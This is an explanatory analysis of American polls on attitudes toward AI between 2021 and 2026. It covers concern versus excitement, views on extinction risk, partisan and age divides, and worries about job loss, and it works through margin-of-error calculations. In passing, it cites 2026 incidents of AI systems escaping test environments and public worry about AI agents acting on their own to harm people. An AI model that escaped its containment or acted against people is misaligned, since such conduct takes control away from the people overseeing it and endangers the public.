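Pew Research Center has asked American adults the same question in the same words six times, so its results can show when opinion changed. The question is whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The share answering "more concerned" was 37% in 2021, 38% in 2022, 52% in 2023, 51% in 2024, 50% in 2025 and 52% in June 2026.

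Concern rose by 15 points in five years, and 14 of those points came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The differences since 2023 are within the margin of error of about 2.5 points for comparing two polls the size of Pew's latest, but the 14-point jump is far outside it. On balance, more of the shift came from people who felt equally concerned and excited than from those who were more excited than concerned. The first group fell from 46% to 36% between the two surveys, and the second fell from 15% to 10%.

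A change of wording does not explain the jump. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, notes that in 2021 Pew began with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". Pew dropped that wording before the jump, and the figure barely changed at the time.

### ChatGPT and the warnings of 2023

Pew conducted the 2022 survey from December 12 to 18 and the 2023 survey from July 31 to August 6. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, only 12 days before the earlier survey began, so few respondents could have used it much. In the seven months between the surveys, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time and OpenAI released GPT-4. The open letter, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the lab leaders' extinction statement also came during those months.

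Any of these events could have caused the rise, and one poll before them and one after cannot show which did. Monthly polls would have helped somewhat. A rise in January or February 2023 would have pointed to the chatbots, because the warnings were not yet national news. A rise that began in March would have been harder to interpret, because GPT-4 and the open letter appeared within about a week of each other. The causes are also hard to separate because reporters had more reason to cover a warning about AI once their readers had used ChatGPT, and readers who had seen a machine write a passable essay had more reason to believe the warning.

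Concern about AI was still at 50% in 2025, after interest in extinction stories had faded, which suggests that it did not depend on a steady supply of them. Personal use does not explain the later figures much better, since chatbot use grew by about half between early 2024 and early 2026 while national concern hardly changed. Perhaps many people formed their first real opinion of AI in 2023, and later news and experience had less effect on it.

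Research!America's polling, which began before ChatGPT, shows a shift in the same general direction as Pew's. In *As AI becomes mainstream, public opinion shifts* (2026), the share choosing a statement that AI presents significant risks, such as job loss or data abuse, rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026. The share choosing a statement about its tremendous potential fell from about 52% to 43%. The series has no data between 2020 and early 2024, so it cannot date the change more precisely than Pew's can.

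### Surveys that followed a different course

Gallup and Bentley University ask whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share answering "more harm" fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Pew's figure, by contrast, barely changed from 2023 to 2025 and rose by 2 points the following year.

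Both results can be right because the questions measure different things. A person can feel more worried than excited about AI and still think it does as much good as harm, the answer 52% gave Gallup in 2026. Someone who was already more concerned than excited and has since become much more concerned would give Pew the same answer as before, but might well move from "equal amounts" to "more harm" in Gallup's survey.

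A telephone poll supports Gallup's finding that opinion of AI worsened before the spring of 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that Americans were using AI more while their views of it became more negative. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points from April 2025.

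Quinnipiac finished interviewing on March 23 and Gallup on May 11, too early for either result to reflect the summer's escapes from test environments or Jacob Coxon's resignation. The job-loss essays of February 2026 and the spreading fight over data centers could have affected the results, but neither poll shows that they did. Ignorance does not explain the shift well, because people became less favorable to AI while becoming more familiar with it. Gallup found that 70% of adults considered themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024.

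The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found no such worsening within 2026. In February and March, 42% of its respondents expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States over the next 10 years. In June and July, 39% did, according to the center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The unrounded decline was 2.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a 7.2-point fall to a 2.4-point rise. That range includes zero, so there may have been no change.

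Annenberg could check this unusually well because 1,241 people took part in both surveys, which removed the differences that arise when each survey samples new people. Their answers fell by an average of 1.4 points, which was not statistically significant either. Many individuals changed their answers, and the correlation between a person's two answers was 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. John Zaller's theory of improvised survey answers would predict roughly this pattern, and the individual changes largely cancelled out.

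In the same panel, opposition to new data centers in the respondent's own area rose from 49% to 61% in four months, an increase far too large to be chance. But respondents did not become more pessimistic about what AI would do to the country.

### Why surveys from the same year disagree

Wording accounts for much of the disagreement. In February 2026, Pew asked its panel about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, a question much closer to Annenberg's than to Pew's question on concern. Pew Research Center's *Americans predict AI’s impact on society, them will be more negative* (2026) reports that 40% answered negative, 16% positive and 31% equally both. Annenberg, which began interviewing a separate panel on the same day, got 42%, 17% and 32%. The two organizations' results differed by at most 2 points, while Pew's impact and concern questions, asked about four months apart, gave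 negative shares of 40% and 52%.

Roser compared five recent surveys for Our World in Data, a research publication, and found more negative than positive answers in all of them. All five used probability samples. Quinnipiac conducted its survey by telephone, and the others were online. Roser left out opt-in polls, citing one in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew asked its probability panel the same question, 3% agreed. The latest of the five is the ABC News, *Washington Post* and Ipsos poll described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026).

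| Survey | Dates in 2026 | Subject of the question | Negative | Positive | Middle answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June 22–28 | Feelings about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% | 37% |
| Gallup | May 4–11 | Harm or good | 39% | 9% | 52% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | June 16–July 19 | Impact on the US over 10 years | 39% | 18% | 35% |
| Quinnipiac University | March 19–23 | Harm or good in day-to-day life | 55% | 34% | None |
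| ABC News | October 9–13 | Good or bad for society | 57% | 42% | None |

Offering a middle answer makes a large difference to how hostile the public looks. Among people who picked a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey, which offered a middle answer, but only 58% were negative in the ABC poll, which did not. The questions differ in other ways, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that people who would choose the middle split fairly evenly when they have to pick a side. Roser correctly notes that negative answers in Pew's survey outnumber positive ones by more than five to one, but that ratio would probably be much lower if Pew made everyone choose. His broader conclusion, that more Americans are negative than positive, does not depend on the middle answer.

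### Who changed

The percentage of Americans who told Pew Research Center they were more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. The table gives the percentages.

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
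| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in every age group between 2022 and 2023. After that, it slipped to 39% among adults under 30 and then rose by 8 points in each of the next two years, while among people aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Adults under 30 were the least concerned group in 2021, but by 2026 only people over 65 were more concerned.

Gallup found the same change using a different panel and question. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. Annenberg's figure for the same age group fell from 53% to 47% between its two waves, but it interviewed only a little over 200 young adults each time, and the margin of error on that difference is about 12 points. Some of the long-term change also comes from new people entering the age group. Adults aged 18 to 29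 in 2026 were 13 to 24 in 2021, so the youngest were too young for Pew's first survey.

A general increase in frightening news cannot easily explain why young adults grew more worried while people in their fifties grew less worried. Coverage might have reached young adults more. In Annenberg's summer wave, 89% of them had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, compared with about 70% of people over 50. But hearing a lot about AI does not always go with expecting harm from it. Among heavy users of AI, 91% had heard at least a moderate amount about it, yet only 29% expected a negative impact on the country, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month.

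Even if heavy users of AI worry less, use may not be what calms them, since people who already dislike AI may avoid it. Young adults use AI more than people over 65 but expect worse from it, which is hard to explain by familiarity. Their circumstances, such as the prospect of looking for a first job, may contribute, and so may distrust. Gallup found that the share of adults under 30 with no trust at all in businesses to use AI responsibly rose from 29% to 41% in one year.

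Differences between the parties were smaller. Roser reports that in Pew's June 2026 survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited, and only about one in ten in either party was more excited than concerned.

### September 2026 as a natural test

The burst of extinction coverage in September 2026 allowed an unplanned before-and-after comparison, because Ipsos had already been asking Americans, on behalf of Reuters, whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society. It asked again in a four-day poll that ended on September 20, twelve days after Coxon's post. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% answered "negative", up from 36% in August and the highest share since the question began in March. In the same poll, 69% said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more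 oversight.

Judging whether the 3-point rise was real requires the size of both samples. The September poll had 1,277 respondents. Reuters compared it with "last month" without saying which poll it meant, and Ipsos completed at least three for Reuters in August. Ipsos (2026) interviewed 4,505 adults from July 29 to August 3, and two later Ipsos polls covered 1,166 from August 14 to 17 and 1,215 from August 21 to 24. The calculation below uses the last of these, which was closest to Coxon's post, and then tries the others.

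For a share p in a simple random sample of n people, the variance due to chance is p(1 − p)/n.

- August: 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,215 = 0.0001896
- September: 0.39 × 0.61 / 1,277 = 0.0001863
- Variance of the difference, which is the sum of the two: 0.0003759
- Standard error, its square root: 0.0194, or 1.94 points
- Margin at 95% confidence: 1.96 × 1.94 = 3.8 points

Ipsos reported a design effect of 1.07 for its early August poll, meaning that weighting raised the variance by 7%. If the same factor applies here, the margin of error becomes 3.8 × √1.07, or 3.9 points, so the true change could have been anything from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 7. If opinion had not changed, chance would produce a gap of 3 points or more, in either direction, about 13% of the time.

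The 3-point rise, from 36% to 39%, is not statistically significant by the usual standard, whichever poll Reuters meant. The margin of error for the change is 4.0 points with the mid-August sample and 3.1 with the much larger early August sample. Rounding could change the result for the larger sample, since the published figures are compatible with a rise of anywhere from 2 to 4 points. For a 3-point rise to be significant, each poll would have needed about 2,000 respondents. An 80% chance of detecting a real rise of that size would have required about 4,000 in each.

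The "highest level" in the Reuters story is weak evidence that opinion changed. If Ipsos took seven monthly readings from March to September and opinion never moved, the latest would still be the highest one time in seven. The positive share did not obviously fall either. It was 11% in September, about the same as the 10% Ipsos had found in its earlier comparison of American and global attitudes.

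The poll is better at detecting a large shift, since a 10-point swing would have been well outside the margin of error. No shift close to the one in 2023 had appeared in this measure after almost two weeks of heavy coverage, which most people said they had followed at least in part. Even if the whole 3-point rise was real and came entirely from the 69% who had followed the news, the increase among them was only about 4 points.

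But the question was about AI's present effect on society, so it was not well suited to detecting fear of extinction. Someone persuaded by Evan Hubinger that superintelligence might kill everyone within a decade could consistently say that today's AI does as much good as harm. The question about following the news was also about companies calling for a slower pace. Someone could have followed Dario Amodei's essay and missed Coxon, or the reverse.

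### Whether the change lasted

No pollster appears to have repeated the Reuters/Ipsos question in a poll published between October and early December 2026, so nobody can yet say whether the small September rise lasted, grew or disappeared. An ABC poll of October 9 to 13, also conducted by Ipsos, found that 57% called AI bad for society. That figure is not directly comparable with the 39% recorded three weeks earlier, because almost everyone in the ABC poll chose good or bad, while half of the September respondents chose neither positive nor negative. The ABC poll therefore provides very little evidence of a trend, though it can serve as a starting point for later comparisons.

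Publication dates can mislead in the same way. Chapman University released its annual survey of American fears on October 20, six weeks after Coxon's post, and AI appeared in the top 10 for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and fear of AI hurting the economy ranked seventh. But Chapman had collected the answers in the spring, as Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) noted, so the post could not have influenced them.

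Chapman's ranking shows that fear of AI was already widespread. AI's effect on the environment ranked just below high medical bills, which were 18th, and AI replacing people at work was also in the top 25. As in Annenberg's survey, people who used AI a lot worried about it less. A rank measures change less well than a percentage because a fear can rise in the list when other fears decline or when researchers split it into differently worded items. Pew also published an analysis of partisan views on September 16, at the height of the coverage, using answers from June.

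In a YouGov poll for *The Economist* conducted during the episode, on September 18–21, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports rising concern, but a rise in YouGov's opt-in panel is weaker evidence than one in a probability sample.

### What before-and-after polls can show about cause

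Even a clear rise in worry in September would not have shown that extinction warnings caused it. The launch of Astra, the lab leaders' calls for a slower pace and the campaigns against data centers all happened in the same few weeks. National polls taken before and after those weeks measure the combined effect of everything that happened in between. Worry may also have been rising already, in which case part of any increase would have happened without Coxon.

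Larger changes in opposite directions can also produce a small total change. President Trump called the danger a hoax on September 14, three days before Ipsos began interviewing. If his posts reassured some Republicans while Coxon alarmed other people, the two effects would partly cancel in the national figure. YouGov found a 24-point gap between the parties, much wider than the 7-point gap in Pew's June survey, which is consistent with this. But YouGov asked a different question of a different kind of panel, so the parties may have been just as far apart on YouGov's question in August.

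Comparing people who followed the news with people who did not would not show whether the coverage made anyone more worried, because people choose what they follow. Those already worried about AI were probably more likely to read about Amodei's call for a slowdown, so readers would look more worried than non-readers even if the articles had no effect. A survey already under way when Coxon posted would allow a better comparison. Researchers could compare people who answered on September 6 or 7 with similar people who answered on September 9 or 10, leaving little time for other events to affect their answers. This would measure only the immediate reaction and would need a large sample over those few days.

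Annenberg's panel could provide evidence on lasting change. Annenberg already has two answers from each of 1,241 people, both given before the episode. If it asks them the same question again, it can see whose expectations worsened, and whether those people had been hearing more about AI, using it less or living near a proposed data center.

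## What polls on human extinction measure

Questions about AI in daily life do not measure fear of extinction, and results vary widely among polls with direct questions about extinction. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported a June poll for the online magazine The Argument in which 27% of voters thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 73% of adults were concerned that AI could threaten human survival.

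The burst of coverage between those two polls could explain some of the gap, but a similar gap appeared the year before. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 16% of respondents picked AI as one of the most likely causes of extinction. Two months later, 53% of respondents to a YouGov poll for Yahoo said AI was likely to destroy humanity. Both samples came from YouGov's opt-in panel, so the different questions probably explain most of the 37-point gap.

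Two other polls fall between the extremes. The London firm Public First conducted one for Politico in the week after Jacob Coxon's post, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) describes its results. In the other, YouGov (2026) asked a question about concern that it has repeated since 2023. Quotation marks in the table show the pollsters' own words.

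| Poll | Question | Answers counted | Sample | Dates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, ranking of causes | Which causes are "the most likely to cause human extinction" | AI, as one of up to three choices from 11 named causes | 1,128 adult citizens, opt-in panel | August 14–16, 2025 | 16% |
| Jain, for The Argument | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | Likely | 3,008 registered voters | May 29–June 3, 2026 | 27% |
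| YouGov, recurring question | "How concerned, if at all, are you" that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | Very or somewhat concerned, out of four levels and "not sure" | 1,099 adult citizens, opt-in panel | March 31–April 2, 2026 | 45% |
| Yahoo and YouGov | Whether AI is likely to destroy humanity | Likely | US adults, opt-in panel | October 2025 | 53% |
| Politico, in The Express Tribune | How great a risk there is that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity | "Almost certain", "significant" or moderate | 2,064 adults, online | September 13–15, 2026 | 63% |
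| Quinnipiac University | Concern that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | Very or somewhat concerned, out of four levels | US adults | Published September 30, 2026 | 73% |

### How the question changes the number

The Politico result depends heavily on which answers count as agreement. In the poll, 17% called the destruction of humanity almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk, and 26% saw a moderate one. The total is 63% if all three groups count, but 37% without those who saw a moderate risk. According to Landymore, 22% saw a very small risk or none.

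People can see a moderate risk of extinction without expecting it to happen. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and someone who fully agreed with him might well call that risk significant but could still think humanity would probably survive. The Argument's 27% lies between Politico's 17% and 37%, which suggests that the two polls' findings differ less than their headline figures do.

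Quinnipiac's figure is 28 points higher than YouGov's, partly because 18% of YouGov's respondents chose "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's gave no answer. Among YouGov respondents who gave an opinion, 54% were concerned, which reduces the gap to about 20 points. Counting rules do not explain the difference, because both polls add together "very" and "somewhat" concerned.

The two pollsters also described different outcomes. YouGov asked about the end of the human race, but Quinnipiac asked about something that could threaten survival, which might include a disaster that most people lived through. The threat also doesn't have to come from AI escaping human control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Milder wording can easily produce majorities. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026),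 most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, which could happen without everyone being killed.

Someone may also think extinction is likely but too distant to worry about. In April 2023, YouGov asked the same people how likely nine possible causes of extinction were and how concerned they were about each. Of those asked, 62% thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, but 42% were concerned about it, perhaps because some believers don't regard such an ending as a disaster. For AI, the two figures were nearly equal, at 44% for likelihood and 46% for concern.

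Polls that use the word "likely" instead of "concerned" do not reliably produce lower numbers. Their results range from 27% in The Argument's poll to 53% in Yahoo's. Some people may take "destroy humanity" to mean the collapse of civilization, which is easier to imagine than the death of every person. The Argument interviewed only registered voters, a group that excludes some of the young adults who worry most about extinction.

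A deadline can change the answer much more. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18% thought humanity was at least somewhat likely to end, from any cause, within the next decade, and 51% within the next thousand years. YouGov's question about AI sets no deadline, and Politico's respondents were judging what AI might eventually do. Both questions count someone who fears extinction from AI in the year 2500 the same as someone who accepts Coxon's warning about the end of this decade, so the results cannot show how many Americans agree with him.

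### AI beside nuclear war

The lowest figure in the table comes from a question in which people had to choose among dangers. In August 2025, 55% picked nuclear war as one of the most likely causes of extinction, 34% climate change, 26% a pandemic and 22% a meteor or asteroid. AI came fifth with 16%, just ahead of volcanoes and tsunamis.

Mentioning nuclear war in the same survey does not by itself make people less concerned about AI. YouGov showed this in 2023, after critics complained that its first poll had asked about AI overtaking human intelligence, and then about a pause in AI development, before asking about extinction. The second version dropped the intelligence question, moved the pause question to the end, and listed AI beside eight other threats, including nuclear war. It also let people say that AI could not possibly end humanity, which 10% did. In both polls, 46% of respondents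 were concerned about AI.

The limit of three choices matters more, but it is only part of the explanation. The percentages in the 2025 poll add up to 208, so the 90% who did not answer "don't know" picked about 2.3 causes each. Many of those who left out AI could have added it without removing another cause. They apparently did not consider it one of the most likely causes, though they might have said they were concerned about it if YouGov had asked.

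Naming a specific cause can also raise concern. In the second 2023 poll, 43% were concerned about humanity ending from any cause, but 66% were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it. YouGov called this a conjunction fallacy, the error of thinking a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it, although respondents were rating their concern rather than probability. The same thing seems to happen with technology. In a separate YouGov survey, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, although that category includes both AI and nuclear weapons. People may find it hard to worry about a category until someone names an example.

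### YouGov's question since 2023

YouGov first asked its question in April 2023, shortly after the open letter calling for a pause, and 46% of 20,810 adults were concerned. YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. The share then fell to 36% in a survey that ended on December 3, 2024, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. By April 2026 the share was 45%, close to the April 2023 level.

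The April 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points, so the margin for a difference between two polls of that size is about 5.4 points. The 7-point fall to late 2024 exceeded that margin, and the 6-point rise in the spring of 2025 narrowly exceeded it. The 1-point difference between the first and last polls is too small to show a change.

The fall in concern about extinction fits the idea that news coverage sustains it, because it came as interest in the subject was fading, while Pew's measure of general concern stayed near 50%. The recovery fits much less well, because it was largely complete by June 2025, more than a year before the September 2026 episode. Over the same months, YouGov's respondents also became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, so the renewed concern about extinction may have been part of a broader change in mood. The April 2026 poll came shortly after the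 Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy had asked why people no longer talked about an AI apocalypse, so evidently nearly half the public could report concern about extinction without hearing much about it.

Fear of extinction and concern about AI in daily life were also concentrated in different groups. In April 2023, 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people 65 and older. Pew's survey that summer found that older people were much more likely to be concerned about AI in general. Among people who often used AI tools, 63% were worried about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Age may explain some of that difference, since young adults use AI more. Still, the results show that a person can enjoy using a chatbot and fear what later AI systems might do.

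### The new political divide

In 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI would end humanity. Since then, concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Chance is unlikely to explain a change of 19 points, even though small groups within a poll have large margins of error. If each poll included about 300 liberals and weighting had the same effect as in April 2026, the margin of error on the change would be about 10 points. The 3-point difference between the two groups in 2023 could easily have been due to chance.

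Cues from political leaders are an obvious possible explanation for why concern rose among liberals but not conservatives. President Trump has promoted AI as an economic priority, and he called the danger a hoax in September 2026. If conservatives had simply followed him, their concern should have fallen, and it did not, but his influence may have kept it from rising. Liberals may also have become more suspicious of AI because he and his allies in the technology industry supported it. Both possibilities fit the figures, but both are hard to distinguish from a general rise in concern that for some reason did not extend to conservatives.

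Other polls suggest that extinction is not yet a standard partisan issue. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk, and about the same share of each group considered the end of humanity almost certain. Josh Marshall, writing in Talking Points Memo the day the poll came out, saw little difference between the parties (*AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?*, 2026). The Associated Press reported in October that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's performance on AI. It also reported that few thought either party was better at handling the issue, which gives voters less reason to adopt a party's view on it.

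Public First interviewed people from September 13 to 15, and Trump posted his remarks on the 14th, so some respondents answered before he posted. Comparing Trump voters interviewed before and after the posts would test his influence directly, though each group might be too small to show a modest effect.

Differences in personal use are a weaker explanation. In a March poll by YouGov (2026), 18% of very liberal people regularly used AI, compared with 28% of very conservative people. If regular use reassures people, this could help explain the divide. But frequent users were more frightened than others in 2023, so the relationship would need to have reversed since.

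Liberals may instead have become more pessimistic about many things while a Republican was president. If so, they should also have become more worried about nuclear war and pandemics, which YouGov could check by repeating its 2023 questions on all nine causes. The August 2025 ranking can't replace those questions because it gave respondents only three choices. Fewer Democrats than Republicans picked AI (12% and 18%), but 56% of Democrats used a choice on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

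Clearer Thinking, an organization that studies reasoning and decision-making, found no statistically significant relationship between political alignment and overall concern about AI. But its measure covered 16 concerns, so it could miss a divide on only one of them. For example, conservatives in its study were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. The evidence for a new divide on extinction is good, but it comes mainly from one company's opt-in panel, and the cause of the divide is unknown.

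### Whether AI leaders believe their own warnings

Politico also asked why some AI leaders warn that the technology could kill humanity. About half of respondents said these leaders believed their warnings, while 26% said the warnings were marketing meant to make AI products seem more powerful or important, a charge critics also made in September.

Respondents had to choose between motives that can coexist, since an executive may fear a technology and still profit from describing its power. The question was also about leaders, not employees such as Coxon who had quit. A person can consider a warning sincere but wrong.

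Belief in the danger also does not depend entirely on believing the leaders. If 63% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk and about half thought the leaders were sincere, then at least about 13% saw the risk without saying the leaders were sincere. Other people, the summer's hacking incidents or films may have persuaded them.

People can think AI leaders are sincere without trusting them. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. If both polls describe the public accurately, at least a quarter of Americans distrust these leaders but think they believe their own warnings. People may trust an admission of danger more when it comes from someone with a reason to deny it. They may also distrust the leaders because the leaders keep building something they say could kill everyone.

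### How firmly people hold these beliefs

Some people who tell a pollster they fear extinction from AI would say the same about almost any cause. In an April 2023 YouGov poll, 25% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, and 10% were concerned about all nine causes listed. When YouGov made people choose among causes in 2025, only 2% picked aliens. The figure for AI also fell between the two kinds of question, from 46% to 16%, but this was a much smaller proportional drop. This suggests that people hold their fear of AI with more conviction than their fear of aliens, though with less than the 46% figure implies.

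In YouGov's April 2026 poll, 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI ending humanity. More were very concerned about harms that people had already seen, with 63% very concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake videos and recordings that AI can make) and 45% about job losses.

The Argument's poll supports the same conclusion, because nearly all the voters who thought extinction was likely left AI off their list of top issues. Jain argued that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives. This is plausible, but people who sincerely expect a disaster might also leave it off a list of political priorities because they feel powerless to prevent it.

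Pollsters could learn more by asking the same people twice, a few months apart, and by asking for a percentage instead of a word such as "likely". They could then ask what respondents think would happen. If respondents gave roughly the same answer both times, gave a reason for it and kept it after hearing a counterargument, it could be called a belief. Jain thinks public opinion on AI is still too unsettled for anyone to know its political consequences. He compared it with opinion on abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, when polls showed that the change would be unpopular but gave little indication of how badly it would hurt Republicans.

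## Worry about jobs compared with experience of job loss

Far more Americans expect AI to reduce employment than expect it to end the human race. In June 2026, 71% told Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Only 5% expected more jobs, the same share as in 2024.

Quinnipiac University found a larger rise in less time. The share of adults who thought AI was likely to decrease the number of job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share expecting an increase fell from 13% to 7%. The margin of error in 2026 was 3.3 points. If the earlier poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference is 4.7 points, so the 14-point rise is too large to attribute to chance. Gallup (2026) also reported that more Americans than in past years expected AI to cut jobs within a decade.

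Dario Amodei's forecast and the essays of February 2026 appeared between the two Quinnipiac polls. But AI models also improved in those months, and employers were hiring cautiously, so the dates alone can't show that the warnings caused the rise. Comparing what people expect for the country with what they expect for themselves provides a little more evidence.

### Fear for one's own job

Quinnipiac University (2026) has asked employed adults three times how concerned they are that AI may make their jobs obsolete. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was 24% in May 2023, 21% in April 2025 and 30% in March 2026. With about 800 workers in each poll, the margin of error for a change between two polls is roughly 6 points. The 9-point rise since 2025 is larger than that, but the 6-point rise since 2023 only equals it.

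Gallup asks workers about technology in general. The Columbian reported that the share who feared their jobs would become obsolete rose from 15% in 2021 to 22% in 2023, almost entirely because the figure for college graduates more than doubled. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, put the share at 27%, up 7 points in a year. That was a record, according to dpa-AFX's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs To Technology* (2026). Gallup's figure for 2025 was therefore about 20%. Both pollsters found that personal fear was no higher in 2025 than in 2023 and then rose.

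Far more people say they are worried when the question includes their family. In June 2026, 53% of adults worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work, and 37% did not worry at all, according to Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). A month earlier, YouGov (2026) found that 51% were somewhat or very worried that AI would replace jobs they and their families depended on.

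| Pollster | Date in 2026 | Subject of the question | Who answered | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | June | AI will lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | Adults | 71% |
| Quinnipiac University | March | AI is likely to decrease job opportunities | Adults | 70% |
| Reuters | June | Worry about someone in the household losing work | Adults | 53% |
| YouGov | May | Worry about jobs the family depends on | Adults | 51% |
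| Quinnipiac University | March | Concern that AI may make one's own job obsolete | Employed adults | 30% |
| Saad, for Gallup | Published September | Worry that technology could make one's own job obsolete | Workers | 27% |

YouGov has the longest frequent series on personal worry. Twice a year since January 2021, it has asked working adults how worried they are that their "type of work could be automated" within their lifetime (Our World in Data, *How worried are Americans about being automated out of a job?*, 2026). Each survey has only 460 to 568 respondents. With 500, the margin of error on a difference between two surveys is about 6 percentage points before weighting, so the series can show a large change over several years but not the effect of one forecast. The question also covers the rest of a respondent's life, so a 25-year-old who expects machines to do her work in 2070 could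 be worried without fearing she will lose her present job.

### Why people fear more for the country than for themselves

Quinnipiac's 70% and 30% figures are compatible. If AI eliminated one job in ten, everyone could correctly predict fewer jobs while nine workers in ten correctly expected to keep theirs. Even at 20% unemployment, the worst case in Amodei's forecast, four-fifths of the labor force would be working.

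Part of the gap also comes from comparing a forecast with a worry. Reuters and Ipsos asked about worry both times and found a smaller difference. In August 2025, 71% of respondents were concerned that AI would put "too many people out of work permanently", according to a Reuters story in the Philippine newspaper BusinessWorld. That is 18 points above the household figure from June 2026.

A household can also contain several people at risk. If two workers live together and each independently has a 30% chance of losing a job, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. The chance of losing a job is not the same as worry about losing it, and couples often depend on the same local economy, so their risks may not be independent. Still, the example shows how 30% and 53% could describe the same public.

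News is a plausible source of the national fear because people know their own work firsthand but learn about everyone else's from other people, including journalists. Communication researchers call this the impersonal impact hypothesis, which holds that the media change people's view of the risks to society more readily than their view of the risks to themselves. If so, a plumber who reads a story about a white-collar bloodbath would come to believe that office workers are in trouble but would still expect people to need plumbers.

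In Quinnipiac's poll, 73% of blue-collar workers expected AI to reduce job opportunities, about the same as the 71% of white-collar workers. Only 18% of blue-collar workers used AI in their jobs, compared with 49% of white-collar workers, and fewer were concerned about becoming obsolete themselves (22% compared with 32%). Most blue-collar workers who expected AI to reduce job opportunities probably did not form that view by using it at work.

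Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to expect fewer jobs nationally, 78% to 61%, but when Quinnipiac asked employed people about their own jobs, 24% of Democrats and 26% of Republicans were concerned. This pattern would be surprising if people based their views of the country on their workplaces, but it could easily arise if they based them on political leaders and the news each side follows. However, 61% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans told Reuters and Ipsos that they worried about their own households, which weakens this argument.

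The gap is older than ChatGPT and insiders' recent warnings, so those warnings can't have created it, although earlier headlines about automation could have contributed. Pew Research Center's *How Americans see automation and the workplace in 7 charts* reported in 2019 that the public expected robots to take over much human work, but most workers did not expect this to affect their own. Only 37% of employed adults thought robots or computers would be doing their type of work by 2050, according to the copy republished by the World Economic Forum (2019).

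Some good explanations don't involve the news. One is ordinary concern for other people. A retired teacher has no job to lose, but she may reasonably worry about former students who are looking for one. Another is optimism about oneself. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, thought people found it easier to forecast a worse job market than to imagine losing out in it. Workers may also know more about their own jobs, including the parts a machine would do badly, and judge other people's jobs by their titles.

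Voters who expect AI to change their lives are also more negative about its effects than those who say it already has. In February 2026, Change Research surveyed 1,741 voters for *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026). Among those who said AI had already changed their lives, 37% called the change mostly negative and 33% mostly positive. Among those who expected it to change their lives within five years, 43% expected mostly negative effects and 25% mostly positive ones. When asked to describe the changes in their own words, about one in five mentioned job losses or the concentration of wealth, the most common answer.

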